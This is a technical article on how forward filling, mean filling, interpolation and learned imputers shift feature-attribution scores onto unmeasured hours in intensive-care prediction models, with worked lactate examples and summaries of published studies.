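# How forward filling and other imputation distort feature attributions in clinical time series

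## Gaps in clinical records, how they are filled, and what attribution scores measure

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input contributed. In hospital medicine, researchers apply it to models that estimate a patient's risk of death, sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to infection) or a long stay. These models usually take a table with one row per hour and one column per variable. Hospital staff do not measure every variable every hour, so whoever prepares the data must fill the empty cells, a step called imputation. A common form is forward filling, which repeats the last measurement until the next one arrives.

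The attribution method then scores every value in the table, including the repeated ones. A heatmap of the scores can link a high predicted risk to a potassium level at 4 a.m., even though the laboratory last received blood the previous afternoon. Anyone who uses the heatmap to tell when the patient got worse will get the time wrong.

### Why the record has gaps

In intensive care, nurses chart heart rate and blood pressure on hourly rounds, and also when a patient is unstable, but measuring blood glucose or pH requires somebody to order a blood draw. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) uses records from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles, where staff took vital signs about once an hour and laboratory tests about once a day. When the records were divided into hourly steps, heart rate was missing from 3% of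 the steps, temperature from 52% and pH from 94%. Staff never measured pH in 31% of the stays.

The data from the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition in predicting sepsis, show the same pattern on a larger scale. They contain hourly records of 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems. In *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, a study of whether the filling method changes which patients a model flags, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) found that 71.9% of values were missing. Of the 26 laboratory variables, 25 were missing from more than 90% of patient-hours, and glucose was missing from 83%. The median gap between consecutive laboratory measurements was 5 hours. A quarter of the gaps lasted 11 hours or more, and the longest was 326 hours, nearly two weeks.

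On an hourly grid, a 5-hour gap between measurements leaves four empty cells for each measured one. This ratio understates how much data is missing, because the median gap includes only time between two measurements. It excludes the hours before a patient's first test, the hours after the last one, and patients who never had the test.

Few of these gaps are accidental. Doctors order a lactate test (lactate rises when tissue is short of oxygen) when they suspect a problem and skip it when the patient looks well. Whether and when a measurement was taken can therefore carry information about the patient. This is called informative missingness. Lipton and colleagues found that for some diseases, the choice of tests could predict the diagnosis as well as the test results could.

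### From the chart to a regular grid

The usual preparation starts with the grid. The analyst cuts the stay into equal steps, typically of one hour, and reduces several readings within a step to one. Lipton and colleagues take their mean. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, keep the last one. Already at this stage it is possible to write down the observation mask, a table of ones and zeros in which $m_{t,i}=1$ means that somebody measured variable $i$ in hour $t$. (Some authors, Lipton among them, use the opposite convention and mark the filled cells with a one.)

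Forward filling comes next. With $x_{t,i}$ for a measured value and $\tilde{x}_{t,i}$ for what ends up in the cell, the rule is

$$
\tilde{x}_{t,i}=\begin{cases}
x_{t,i} & \text{if } m_{t,i}=1,\\
x_{s,i} & \text{if } m_{t,i}=0 \text{ and } s \text{ is the latest earlier hour with } m_{s,i}=1,\\
c_i & \text{if there is no such hour.}
\end{cases}
$$

The constant $c_i$ fills the gap before a patient's first measurement, when there is no earlier value to carry forward. Lipton and colleagues use the median of the training data. The open-source health-record package ehrapy uses the mean by default. Bakumenko and colleagues use a preset "normal" value, such as a heart rate of 86.

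The last step is normalisation, which puts variables with different units on one scale. This usually means subtracting the variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero represents an average value. Bakumenko and colleagues normalise after filling, so repeated and preset values can also affect the mean.

For example, suppose lactate has a mean of 2 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 1 mmol/L in the training data, and the laboratory reports two results in eight hours.

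| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured lactate | – | – | 3 | – | – | – | 5 | – |
| Observation mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After filling | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| After normalisation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The model receives the bottom row, in which six of the eight numbers are not measurements. A filled run is a measurement's cell together with the later cells that repeat it. The row contains two filled runs, one from hours 2 to 5 and the other from hours 6 to 7.

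Only the mask distinguishes those six from the other two, and many pipelines drop it. ehrapy's forward-filling function overwrites the table by default, so an analyst who has not saved the mask beforehand loses it. Exact repeats in the filled table suggest filling but don't prove it, since a nurse can chart a temperature of 37.0 twice in a row. Lipton and colleagues point out that even without the mask, a recurrent network, which reads the hours in sequence, could learn to recognise the gaps from these repeats.

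There are still good reasons to fill forward. Lipton and colleagues argue that staff tend to measure a quantity about as often as they expect it to change, which is why they check heart rate far more often than blood pH. If nobody has repeated a test, the old result is probably still roughly right. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* (2025), a study of deaths in intensive care, argues that a missing pH may mean a doctor judged another test unnecessary, in which case carrying the last value forward resembles medical reasoning. Forward filling also uses only past measurements, whereas linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between two measurements, needs a later one that is not yet available at the bedside.

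These arguments are stronger for a gap of 5 hours than for one of 326. They also support treating the filled value only as an estimate of the patient's state, which is weaker than evidence that arose in that hour. An estimate may be enough for a prediction model, but a heatmap with a time axis suggests that the evidence arose in the hour shown.

### Attribution, baseline and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and much later work uses their definition. Let $F$ be the model and $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ its input, here all the cells of the grid in one list. An attribution of the prediction $F(x)$ relative to a baseline $x'$ is a list of numbers $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$.

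The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever might have caused the prediction. It is usually a black image for photographs and often a table of zeros for clinical grids. The meaning of the zeros depends on how the data were prepared. Bakumenko and colleagues describe their all-zero sequence as the absence of measurements, but zero is also the average value of a normalised numerical variable. The same baseline therefore also describes a patient whose blood pressure and temperature are average at every hour. In the lactate example, hours 0 and 1 match this baseline, but the copies in hours 3 to 5 do not.

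An attribution is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x)-F(x').$$

With a baseline risk of 5% and a predicted risk of 40%, the scores of all cells then sum to 35 percentage points. Completeness fixes this total, but methods differ in how they divide it among the cells.

### Four families of attribution methods

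Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves all inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. At each point on the way it takes the gradient, that is, the rate at which the output changes with input $i$. It averages these rates and multiplies by the distance that the input has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

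In practice, a sum over a few dozen steps replaces the integral. Integrated gradients use a path because the gradient at the end point alone can mislead. For example, suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input has raised the output. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. Integrated gradients are complete, meaning the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. An input that equals its baseline scores zero, however much the model relies on that variable elsewhere.

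Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In an explanation a player is the unit that is present or absent and receives a score, for example one grid cell. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the players in $S$ are present, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

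which is the change that $i$ makes on joining, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive. Most models cannot run with inputs left out. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore define $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the values in $S$. A common approximation treats the inputs as independent and draws the absent ones from the training data. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so completeness holds here too; Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. One of their other axioms has the name "missingness", which invites confusion. It gives a score of zero to players that are absent from the input under explanation, and a forward-filled cell, which has a number in it, normally counts as present. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series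 Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, add a different objection: with every cell as a separate player, the method ignores the order of the hours.

Occlusion is the simplest of the four. It replaces one cell, or a group of cells, with some other value $b$ and records how far the prediction moves:

$$a_{t,i}=F(X)-F\big(X \text{ with } x_{t,i} \text{ replaced by } b\big).$$

The choice of $b$ is a removal rule, which determines what replaces an input that the method treats as absent. The replacement could be zero, the variable's mean or a value from another patient, and these can give different scores. Occlusion changes cells one at a time or in groups, so its scores need not add up to any particular total.

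Learned masks test many cells at once. Despite the name they have nothing to do with the observation mask: they are the output of an explanation method. Crabbé and van der Schaar give each cell a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 (irrelevant) and 1 (important). One version of their method blends the cell with a local average $\mu_{t,i}$ of the same variable over nearby hours,

$$\Pi_M(X)_{t,i}=m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}+(1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i},$$

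and an optimiser then adjusts the mask until the prediction stays close to the original while only a chosen fraction of the cells keeps a high value. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, replaces the local average with the output of a small neural network, $\mathrm{NN}(X)$, and trains it together with the mask by minimising

$$\lambda_1\lVert M\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert \mathrm{NN}(X)\rVert_1+\mathcal{L}\big(F(X),F(\Pi_M(X))\big).$$

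The first term keeps the mask small, and the third keeps the prediction close to the original. Without the second term, the network could copy the input, which would make every cell look dispensable. A learned mask has no sign, so it can mark a low blood pressure as important but not show whether that reading raised or lowered the predicted risk.

The four families can give different attributions for very simple models. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). The first two rows below come from their paper, and the other two follow from the definitions, with zero as the replacement value.

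| Method | Score of $x_1=1$ | Score of $x_2=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest mask that preserves the output | 1 | ⅓ |

Integrated gradients give $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller input all along the straight path. Occlusion gives both inputs full scores because setting either to zero brings the output to zero. The mask can shrink $x_2$ to a third of its value before the output changes. None of these results is a mistake, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the first two somewhat subjective. A filled run repeats one number across several neighbouring cells, and each method also divides the credit among those cells in its own way.

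### Filled grids and attribution in intensive-care studies

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these methods on records from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both beat random highlighting in all nine combinations of model and task, but computing Shapley values for all 137,778 mortality predictions would have taken an estimated 300 hours. The article does not state how gaps in the series were handled, so it provides no evidence about filled cells. The number of scores can be very large, because a model that predicts at every time step gets a full table of scores, hours by variables, for each prediction (*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, 2025).

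Other studies document both how they filled gaps and how they computed attributions. In *Explainable time-series deep learning models for the prediction of mortality*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2022) carried the last observation forward over 24 hourly steps and filled the remaining gaps with the training mean. Their models then gave an attention weight, a learned measure of emphasis, to each of the 33 × 24 = 792 cells. The 33 predictors are clinical and demographic variables and include no observation mask. The weights within each hour sum to one, and the researchers summed each variable's weights over time, so their published ranking compares variables but not hours.

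*Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* filled most numerical gaps by linear interpolation and some by carrying values forward. It kept the observation mask, which marks whether a value was recorded, and the time since the last measurement as inputs. It applied integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, which scored the presence of a record for norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, separately from the dose. For one patient who died, the score for the record's presence was high whenever the predicted risk was high.

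The clearest case of forward filling combined with hour-by-hour scores is the model of Bakumenko and colleagues, which predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. Each hour has 76 values, including masks, so integrated gradients scores 3,648 inputs. The software shows the top tenth of the scores as a heatmap and lists unbroken multi-hour windows of high scores. Bakumenko and colleagues value these windows because they show "sustained episodes of abnormal physiology", such as prolonged low scores for movement on the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside test of consciousness) or lasting low blood pressure. In a forward-filled grid, however, an eight-hour window can come from eight readings that agree or from one reading and seven copies. The risk of mistaking copies for repeated readings is smaller for blood pressure, which nurses chart often, than for pH. Bakumenko and colleagues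 leave for future work how the ratio of imputed to observed values affects the system.

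## How filling a gap moves importance away from the measurement

A filling rule $g$ turns the patient's record $r$, a list of measured values and their times, into a complete grid $\tilde{x}=g(r)$. The model $f$ then turns the grid into a risk, so the prediction is $f(g(r))$. A cell-by-cell attribution method uses only $f$ and the finished grid, not $g$, so it treats every cell as an input that could change independently of the others.

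The cells in a forward-filled grid can't vary independently. If a lactate result from 3 a.m. also fills 4 a.m. and 5 a.m., a different result would have changed all three cells. The method still gives the 4 a.m. cell its own score, as if it were a separate fact about the patient. Such scores can accurately describe the model $f$, but a doctor who wants to know which test result raised the risk needs an explanation of $f(g(r))$. The two explanations differ wherever the filling step $g$ has copied, averaged or estimated a value.

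### One measurement, many cells

The chain rule from calculus shows how the two accounts relate. Let $r_k$ be one measured value and $\tilde{x}_t$ the value in the cell for hour $t$. If the measurement changes slightly, the prediction changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f(g(r))}{\partial r_k}=\sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{x}_t}\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde{x}_t}{\partial r_k}.$$

In each product, the left factor is the model's sensitivity to a cell and the right factor is the cell's dependence on the measurement. Under forward filling, that dependence is 1 for every cell in the measurement's filled run $R_k$ and 0 for every other cell, so

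$$\frac{\partial f(g(r))}{\partial r_k}=\sum_{t\in R_k}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{x}_t}.$$

A measurement's effect is the sum of the effects of all cells in its run, including the cell where it was recorded. The same is true of its integrated gradients score as long as the baseline has the same value in every cell of the run, so adding up the scores over the run can recover the measurement's importance. This sum describes the effect of changing the measured value. If staff had never ordered the test, an older value would have filled the same cells, so the sum doesn't describe that case.

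If a model weights every hour equally, and a measurement and its filled copies occupy $L$ cells, the measured cell accounts for only $1/L$ of the measurement's effect. In the PhysioNet sepsis data, the median gap between laboratory results is 5 hours, so on an hourly grid the measured cell would account for a fifth of the effect.

A finer grid further reduces the measured cell's share. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), a study of intensive-care patients, uses 5-minute steps. At that spacing, an hourly blood pressure reading fills 12 cells if copied until the next one, and a laboratory result carried forward for 5 hours fills 60. The measured cell would keep 8.3% of the importance for the blood pressure reading and 1.7% for the laboratory result, although the patient and the measurements are the same as on an hourly grid.

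### Two lactate results over six hours

A small example shows the split in numbers. The laboratory measures a patient's lactate twice: 2 standard deviations above the mean at hour 1, and 3 at hour 5. Forward filling gives the row 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3. The model's score at hour $T$ is

$$F_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}0.5^{\,T-t}\,\tilde{x}_t,$$

so each hour counts half as much as the one after it. The baseline is 0 in every cell. At hour 6 the score is 5.4375.

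| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured lactate | 2 | – | – | – | 3 | – |
| After forward filling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight in the model | 0.03125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Share of the score | 1.1% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 9.2% | 27.6% | 55.2% |

Because this model is a weighted sum, integrated gradients, Shapley values with absent cells set to zero, and occlusion with zero all give each cell an attribution equal to its weight times its value.

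The four filled cells account for 71.3% of the score and the two measured cells for 28.7%. The brightest cell on a heatmap would be hour 6, when nobody drew blood. The result from hour 1 would look negligible at 1.1%, but the run of cells from hour 1 to hour 4 contributes 0.9375, or 17.2% of the score, which is fifteen times the contribution of the hour 1 cell alone. The run from hour 5 contributes 4.5, three times as much as the hour 5 cell alone.

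If the laboratory had measured lactate only at hour 1, every cell in the row would be 2 and the score would be 3.9375. The cell with the real measurement would then receive only 1.6% of the importance, and the five copies would receive the other 98.4%.

Both the copying and the heavier weight the model gives recent hours contribute to these figures. If all six hours had the same weight, the filled cells in the two-measurement case would hold 64.3% of the score instead of 71.3%, so copying alone accounts for most of the shift. The weighting matters much more in the one-measurement case, where equal weights would leave the measured cell with 16.7% instead of 1.6%. Models trained on clinical data often weight recent hours more heavily, for reasons that have little to do with filling.

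The shift occurs even when the copied values are correct. If the patient's true lactate at hour 6 was exactly 3, the filled value would be accurate and the prediction would be sound, but the heatmap would still place 55.2% of the importance at an hour without a measurement.

When the model is not a weighted sum, a measurement and its copy can also mask each other's importance. Take a model that outputs the highest lactate value in the row, here 3. Occlusion that sets one cell at a time to zero gives every cell a score of zero, because hours 5 and 6 both hold a 3 and removing either one leaves the maximum unchanged. The heatmap would be blank for the only variable in the model. Had the record stopped at hour 5, before there was a copy, the same test would have given the hour 5 measurement a score of 1. Shapley values avoid the zeros, giving 0.83 to each of hours 5 and 6 and 0.33 to each of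 the other four, but filled cells still receive 61% of the total.

### The same record under other filling rules

Forward filling is one of several choices of $g$. In the table below, the model is fixed and only the filling rule changes. The last two columns use the chain rule to trace all of the score back to the two measurements.

| Filling rule | Row | Score | Share in filled cells | Due to hour 1 result | Due to hour 5 result |
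|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward filling | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 5.44 | 71.3% | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| Mean | 2, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0 | 1.56 | 0% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| Linear interpolation, then forward | 2, 2.25, 2.5, 2.75, 3, 3 | 5.70 | 72.6% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

In practice, a model trained on mean-filled data would learn different weights from one trained on forward-filled data, so the scores in the table don't show what each pipeline would predict. They show that the filling rule affects how much credit a measurement gets as well as where the credit appears. Even after every cell's score is reassigned to the right measurement, the hour 1 result scores 17.2% under one rule and 4.0% under another.

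#### Mean and default values

In standardized data, a mean-filled cell equals the usual baseline of zero, so integrated gradients give it a score of zero for any model. Occlusion that replaces the cell with zero gives the same score. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, prove a matching result for Shapley values in a linear regression on one variable with randomly missing values. The score of a value $z$ in that regression is $\beta(z-\bar{x})$, where $\beta$ is the slope and $\bar{x}$ the training mean, so a mean-filled value, which has $z=\bar{x}$, scores zero.

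Analysts often measure a variable's overall importance by the average size of its scores across patients. Every mean-filled patient adds a zero to that average, so a variable that staff seldom measure will tend to rank as unimportant. Vo and colleagues add that gaps in the training data can raise importance, because filling with the mean shrinks the variance in the denominator of the slope, but it also shrinks the covariance in the numerator. The slope after mean filling is exactly the slope among patients with a measured value, so random gaps make it noisier but don't tend to raise it.

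The model can still use the gap when this attribution is zero. If the model is flexible and the baseline averages over patients, the attribution can also be nonzero.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, trained explainable boosting machines to predict death using MIMIC-II, an older public database of intensive-care stays. These models mostly add up one curve per variable, and the height of a curve at the patient's value is that variable's contribution. One variable was the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood and is low in sick patients. It was missing for 60% of patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the mean of the observed values, 323.6.

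The risk curve fell as the P/F ratio rose, as expected, but it also dipped sharply at about 323. Chen and colleagues explain that clinicians skip the test when a patient's oxygen supply looks good. Patients with filled values were therefore mostly healthy, and the model learned to associate 323.6 with low risk. An explanation for one of these patients would attribute the lower risk to a middling P/F ratio, when the useful information was that clinicians hadn't thought the test necessary. The dip also endangers patients whose measured ratio is about 323, because the model gives them the low risk of the untested group. An automatic search for such spikes flagged 4 of the 13 continuous variables.

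Some pipelines instead fill with a "normal" value, which differs from the average of a sick population. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* does this before a variable's first measurement. *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling* (2023) uses the middle of the healthy range for most variables. In the lactate example, suppose the average is 2 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst fills with a normal value of 1 mmol/L. A patient with no lactate result has a standardized value of −1 in all six cells, which lowers the score by 1.97. The chain rule cannot pass this credit to a lactate measurement because the patient has none, so the credit belongs to the analyst's choice of default.

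#### Interpolation

Linear interpolation mixes a measurement $x_s$ at hour $s$ with the next one, $x_u$ at hour $u$:

$$\tilde{x}_t=(1-w_t)\,x_s+w_t\,x_u,\qquad w_t=\frac{t-s}{u-s}.$$

Each filled cell now depends on two measurements, in proportions that change from hour to hour. In the example, hours 2 to 4 contribute 1.14 to the score at hour 6. Of this, 0.34 comes from the hour 1 result and 0.80 from the hour 5 result. So about 70% of the importance that a heatmap would show at hours 2 to 4 comes from blood that was not drawn until hour 5.

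In a retrospective study, interpolation also leaks the later result into earlier predictions. At hour 4 the model's score is 3.75 with forward filling and 4.81 with interpolation, and the difference comes entirely from the hour 5 result. An attribution at hour 4 would show this difference as the effect of a lactate level that was already rising. *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling* interpolates between any two recorded values, except for the oxygen content of the air the patient breathes, which it carries forward.

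The circulatory-failure study fills gaps without using later measurements. It carries a value forward for about the variable's usual measurement interval. The filled value then moves in a straight line towards the median of the patient's recent values and stays there until the next measurement. This is a reasonable guess about physiology, but it makes importance harder to trace back to a measurement, because a filled value late in a gap can depend on both the last measurement and an older one that happens to be the median.

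Analysts choose between these rules mainly by how well each one recovers hidden values. Poette, Mouysset and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care*, hid about 30% of the hourly values of four vital signs from 26,167 intensive-care stays. When they hid values at random, the average error was 0.445 standard deviations for linear interpolation, 0.520 for forward filling and 0.952 for the mean. These results may not carry over to laboratory tests, because vital signs have short gaps and only 3.8% of the values were missing to begin with.

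In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) compared imputation methods on records of 886 children on ventilators. Forward filling had the lowest imputation error and generally gave the best predictions. To have true values to compare against, they first built a complete dataset by interpolating and copying neighbouring values, which probably favours forward filling because it also copies. Neither study looked at attributions, and as the lactate example shows, importance ends up in the wrong cell even when the imputation error is zero.

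#### Learned imputers

A learned imputer estimates the missing value from other variables, and often from other hours too, so credit moves between variables. Suppose a patient has no lactate result, and an imputer estimates lactate as −0.8 times blood pressure, both in standard deviations. A blood pressure of −2.5 gives an estimated lactate of 2. If the model's score is lactate minus 0.4 times blood pressure, the score is 2 + 1 = 3, and a cell-by-cell method gives two-thirds of it to lactate. But staff measured only the blood pressure, which gets all 3 when the attribution is computed on $f(g(r))$.

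Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai gave an example of this kind of explanation in a 2019 workshop paper, *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models*. An explanation of a patient's predicted length of stay lists an albumin level of 2.4 as the third most important factor, after last year's readmissions and the creatinine level, but the albumin value was imputed. A clinician who checked the chart would find no albumin test. In a more dangerous scenario, the explanation attributes a low risk to a low imputed value for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, and the physician concludes that somebody has ruled out a heart attack.

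Ahmad and colleagues gave these as illustrations and didn't measure how often they occur. They also showed why analysts still impute. They used hospital data from 76,000 patients to predict length of stay, filling in missing values with MICE, a method that predicts each incomplete variable from the others in turn. The model using these values was off by an average of 2.08 days, compared with 2.46 days for a model given only whether each test had a result.

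Learned imputers can also be systematically wrong, because they learn from the patients whom staff chose to test. Chen and colleagues tried two on the P/F ratio. One was MissForest, which predicts missing values with random forests, and the other averages the most similar patients. The untested patients probably had healthy ratios near 1,000, but both methods filled in much lower values. This lowered the predicted risk of truly sick patients across the range from 0 to 800, whereas the mean fill had caused only a narrow dip in the curve, which was easy to see. The true ratios are unknown, so this account rests on clinical reasoning, but it is a reason not to assume that a more advanced imputer gives a safer explanation.

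#### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values. An analyst who explains each completed version gets a set of scores instead of one. If the imputer draws 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 for hour 6 in the lactate example, the cell's contribution is 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 in turn. Rubin's rules, the standard way to pool such results, average the $M$ scores and give the average a variance of

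$$\bar{W}+\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)B,$$

where $\bar{W}$ is the average variance within a completed version and $B$ is the variance between versions. A large $B$ warns that a score depends on guesswork.

In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) simulated datasets of 1,000 rows, removed 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, filled the gaps and computed 95% confidence intervals for each variable's importance. They repeated every setting 1,000 times and counted how often the intervals contained the importance expected with complete data. With single imputation the intervals were too narrow, and with mean imputation they often missed badly. Multiple imputation with MICE mostly came close to 95% coverage, but partly because MICE overestimated the variance and the resampling method underestimated it, and these errors tended to cancel.

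Their test on real data shows how misleading a single fill can be. They took 1,599 red wines with quality ratings and deleted 40% of the values at random. The prediction error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with multiple imputation and 0.48 with a mean fill. The mean fill roughly preserved the importance ranking of the variables but greatly underestimated the importance of alcohol, the top variable. It also gave a narrower confidence interval for alcohol's importance than the complete data did, even though the estimate was wrong.

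The intervals in this work describe a variable's importance across a whole population. For a single patient, a deployed model normally fills each gap once and makes one prediction, so the numbers it used are known. The spread then indicates only how the score might have changed if somebody had taken the measurement. It doesn't move any credit from the filled cell back to the measurement.

### Measured effects on tabular models

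Most experiments on imputation and explanations use tables with one row per patient or object, where no value repeats over time. They measure how much explanations change when filled values replace real ones, but they can't confirm the 71.3% in the lactate example, which is arithmetic on an invented model. Explanations can change either because a filled value changes the score while the model stays the same, or because training on filled data produces a different model.

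Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, isolate the effect of the filled values by keeping the model fixed. They simulated hospitals that each record a different subset of ten variables, filled in the missing ones and computed each variable's overall Shapley importance. For a linear model, the squared bias of these estimates was 0.111 with a mean fill, against 0.027 when every value was known. MICE did no better, at 0.112. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that switching between standard imputers won't remove the bias. But the simulated variables were independent, so MICE couldn't use one to predict another and could only fill in something like the mean. A learned imputer might do better with related variables such as blood pressure, lactate and pH.

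Vo and colleagues studied the combined effect of both causes. They deleted between 20% and 80% of the values at random from four public datasets, tried six imputers and measured how much the Shapley values differed from those of a model with complete data. Both columns below show mean squared errors for the California housing data with 20% of values missing.

| Treatment of missing values | Prediction error | Error in Shapley values |
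|---|---|---|
| MissForest | 0.174 | 0.061 |
| XGBoost without imputation | 0.223 | 0.354 |
| MICE | 0.239 | 0.077 |
| DIMV (estimates from a normal distribution) | 0.239 | 0.054 |
| Mean | 0.254 | 0.175 |
| SOFT-IMPUTE (matrix completion) | 0.263 | 0.096 |
| GAIN (neural network) | 0.317 | 0.217 |

The method that predicted best did not give the most faithful explanations. Mean imputation predicted slightly better than SOFT-IMPUTE, but its error in the Shapley values was almost twice as large. Latitude was the most important variable in the complete data, but median income ranked first under every method of handling the missing values.

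Vo and colleagues conclude that using XGBoost, a decision-tree method that accepts missing values directly, without imputation can seriously harm explanations. However, their reference is a linear regression on complete data, and a tree model would give different Shapley values even if nothing were missing. On the California data, the XGBoost error hardly changes as missing values increase, from 0.354 at 20% to 0.346 at 80%, which suggests that most of it comes from the change of model. On a smaller diabetes dataset, the error grows from 0.063 to 0.224. Determining how much of the error on either dataset comes from missing values would require a comparison with an XGBoost model trained on complete data.

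Random deletion is also an easier case than hospital data, where tests are missing for a reason. *The Impact of Missing Data Imputation on Model Performance and Explainability* (Baysal Erez, Flokstra and colleagues, 2024) compared random deletion with deletion that depends on the missing values themselves, using seven imputers and random forest models. The error in the Shapley values generally grew with the proportion of missing data. When deletion depended on the values, filling with the mean changed the explanations more than any other imputer did. The three datasets had only 73 to 150 rows, so the ranking of the other imputers may not be reliable.

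A model can classify well even when poor imputation has distorted its feature importance. *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers* (2023) used simulated data in which all features matter equally and their Shapley values should be spread symmetrically around zero. It compared pairs of models that classified well, one trained on well-imputed data and the other on poorly imputed data. According to Vo and colleagues' review of the work, the models trained on poorly imputed data gave misleading feature importance.

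The shift in importance is sometimes too small to matter. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score from the UK Biobank health study, used 38 features and filled the gaps with random draws. As a check, its developers refitted the model with a tree method that handles missing values itself. The same six features ranked highest both times, including age and genetic risk, while length of mobile phone use fell from 25th to 34th place. The developers therefore based their interpretation mainly on features that ranked high both times. This kind of ranking averages over many participants, so errors in individual scores can cancel. A heatmap for one patient isn't averaged this way, and in a forward-filled grid the errors all move importance from the hour of the measurement to later hours.

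## Why the latest hours receive most of the importance

In the lactate example, each hour counted half as much as the one after it. Heatmaps from trained models often look similar, with high scores in the last few hours and low scores before them. If a patient's recent state predicts the outcome better than earlier measurements do, the heatmap accurately reflects both the patient and the model. If the model's design favours recent input, the heatmap accurately reflects the model, but older measurements may still matter clinically. If the attribution method misses older input that the model used, the heatmap misrepresents the model too.

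### When recent values predict better

*HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) compared prediction models on records from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, using 5-minute steps. One task was to predict whether circulatory failure would begin within the next 12 hours. LightGBM, a decision-tree method, received only the current step and scored 38.9 out of 100 for the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model identifies rare events. The best neural network received the whole history and scored 36.8. Adding summaries of each variable's past didn't improve LightGBM's score, and shortening the history didn't lower the scores of the two networks tested this way.

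For respiratory failure, however, the same summaries raised LightGBM's score from 58.5 to 60.4, and one of the networks got steadily worse as it was given less history. A heatmap that shows almost no importance in the early hours could therefore be accurate for one outcome and misleading for another, even in the same hospital.

However, the row for the current step also holds old results, because the benchmark fills gaps forward and laboratory results arrive every couple of hours at best. Without filling, most laboratory cells in that row would be empty, and a model would have to use earlier rows. Forward filling therefore encourages any model to rely mostly on the latest row. This is an inference from how the grid is built, since Yèche and colleagues didn't compare filled with unfilled data.

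The copies also affect the outcome label, because the benchmark constructs its labels from forward-filled data. It defines circulatory failure as a lactate above 2 mmol/L together with either low blood pressure or a drug that supports the circulation. A lactate of 3 mmol/L copied into the current cell therefore meets the lactate criterion.

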